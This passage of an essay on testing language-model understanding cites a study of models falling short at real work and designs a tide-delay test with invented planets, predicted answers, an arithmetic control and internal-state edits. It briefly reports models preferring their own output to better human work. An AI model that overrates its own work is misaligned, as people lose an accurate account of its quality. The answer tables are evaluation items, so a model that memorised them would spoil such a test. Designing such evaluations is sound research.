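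A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, but the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

Falling short of a professional standard does not show a lack of understanding, since most people would also fail to do Epoch's work to Epoch's satisfaction. The ways the models fell short are more informative. Hong found that in research tasks they struggled to pick out the key findings, settled for their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people. Picking out what matters in a body of results is close to what Avigad expects of someone who understands a proof, and a researcher who couldn't do it would hardly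 understand the project fully. If the models could have described good work when asked, their preference for their own work is similar to the potemkin failure, though milder.

The October and November results are compatible because they come from tests of different abilities in different systems. Proving a theorem and recognizing which finding is most important are different abilities, and people who are excellent at one are sometimes poor at the other. A test therefore needs to target an ability narrow enough for the result to have a clear meaning.

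### A test for one narrow target

Take the fact that high tide comes about 50 minutes later each day. To understand why, one has to see that the Moon moves along its orbit while the Earth turns. Let S be the number of days from one new moon to the next, about 29.5. In one day the Earth turns once relative to the Sun, while the Moon moves on by 1/S of a circle. The coast therefore gains on the Moon at 1 − 1/S turns a day, and catching up takes

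1 / (1 − 1/S) = S / (S − 1) days,

which is a day plus 1/(S − 1) of a day. With S = 29.5, the extra time is 1,440/28.5, or about 50 minutes.

If the Moon orbited in the opposite direction, it would move toward the coast as the Earth turned, so the corresponding high tide would come earlier each day, by 1/(S + 1) of a day. These formulas ignore the Sun's pull on the sea, and every question would include an instruction to ignore it.

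The tester begins by writing down the system, which here is one model with fixed weights and no search engine, and a threshold, say what a good secondary-school teacher would accept. The questions concern invented planets with a 24-hour day and one moon, so that no website contains the answers. Before anyone runs the test, the tester also writes down what different systems would say:

| Question | A system that only remembers "50 minutes" | A system with only the formula for a forward moon | A system that sees how the delay arises |
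|---|---|---|---|
| Forward moon, S = 10 | 50 minutes later | 160 minutes later | 160 minutes later |
| Backward moon, S = 10 | 50 minutes later | 160 minutes later | 131 minutes earlier |
| Forward moon, S = 10, with twice the mass | 50 minutes later | 160 minutes later | 160 minutes later, but a higher tide |
| How often does a clock's minute hand pass its hour hand? | No answer | No answer | Every 65.5 minutes |

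The question about mass changes a factor that should not affect the timing. The clock question has the same structure as the tides question, with hours in place of days and S = 12, so it tests whether the model can apply the idea to a new case. The clock puzzle may have appeared in the model's training data, so the tester should also invent versions with runners on a track or two satellites.

For the moons' directions, the tester might ask 40 questions about whether the tide comes earlier or later, with each answer correct for half of them, and set the pass mark at 36. Someone guessing would pass about once in 11 million attempts. A system that is right 95 percent of the time would pass about 95 tests out of 100. The test should also include a control for arithmetic, such as asking for 1,440 ÷ 9 with no mention of the sea. If the model fails the control, the tester discounts its numerical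 answers but can't invent further excuses afterwards.

Next, researchers probe the model's internal state for the direction of the moon's motion while the model works on a problem, and then intervene to change "forward" to "backward". If the model uses that state to work out its answer, the answer for S = 10 should change from 160 minutes later to 131 minutes earlier, and answers about the height of the tide should stay the same. Many models write out their reasoning, so researchers should also change the direction there and check whether the answer changes to match.

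The tester can then say in advance how to read the results:

| Result | On an ability-based account | On a model-based account |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes every group of questions, and the edits change its answers as predicted | Counts for understanding | Counts for understanding |
| It passes every group, but the edits change nothing | Counts for understanding | Leaves the matter open, because the model may have a backup or work in another way |
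| It passes on forward moons but fails on backward moons and clocks | Counts against understanding the delay, and for a narrower ability | Counts against it, unless the right state is present and the model fails to use it |
| It explains the delay correctly but fails the questions about invented planets | Counts against understanding | Counts against it, with the same exception |

To test an account that requires the right causal history, testers would also search the training records for copies of the questions and for accurate sources on the tides that the model could have learned from. A model that passed after training only on a novelist's guesses would satisfy the other accounts but not the causal-history one. The protocol does not test for experience, so anyone who thinks understanding the tides requires it should say so before the test.

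### Giving a person the same test

People should take the same test as the model, under the same conditions. If the model can write out its working, the person should have pencil and paper, and if the person sees a practice question first, the model should too. Many educated adults would say that the Moon causes the tides but then get the question about the backward moon wrong. If the tester decides that these adults still understand the delay well enough, a model that gives the same answers also passes.

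We accept a pupil's answers about the tides without editing the activity in the pupil's brain, because we are familiar with pupils. We are less familiar with language models, and probing and editing their internal activity helps to make up for that by giving us evidence about their understanding. But if the definition of understanding required a successful edit, no person would yet have met it.
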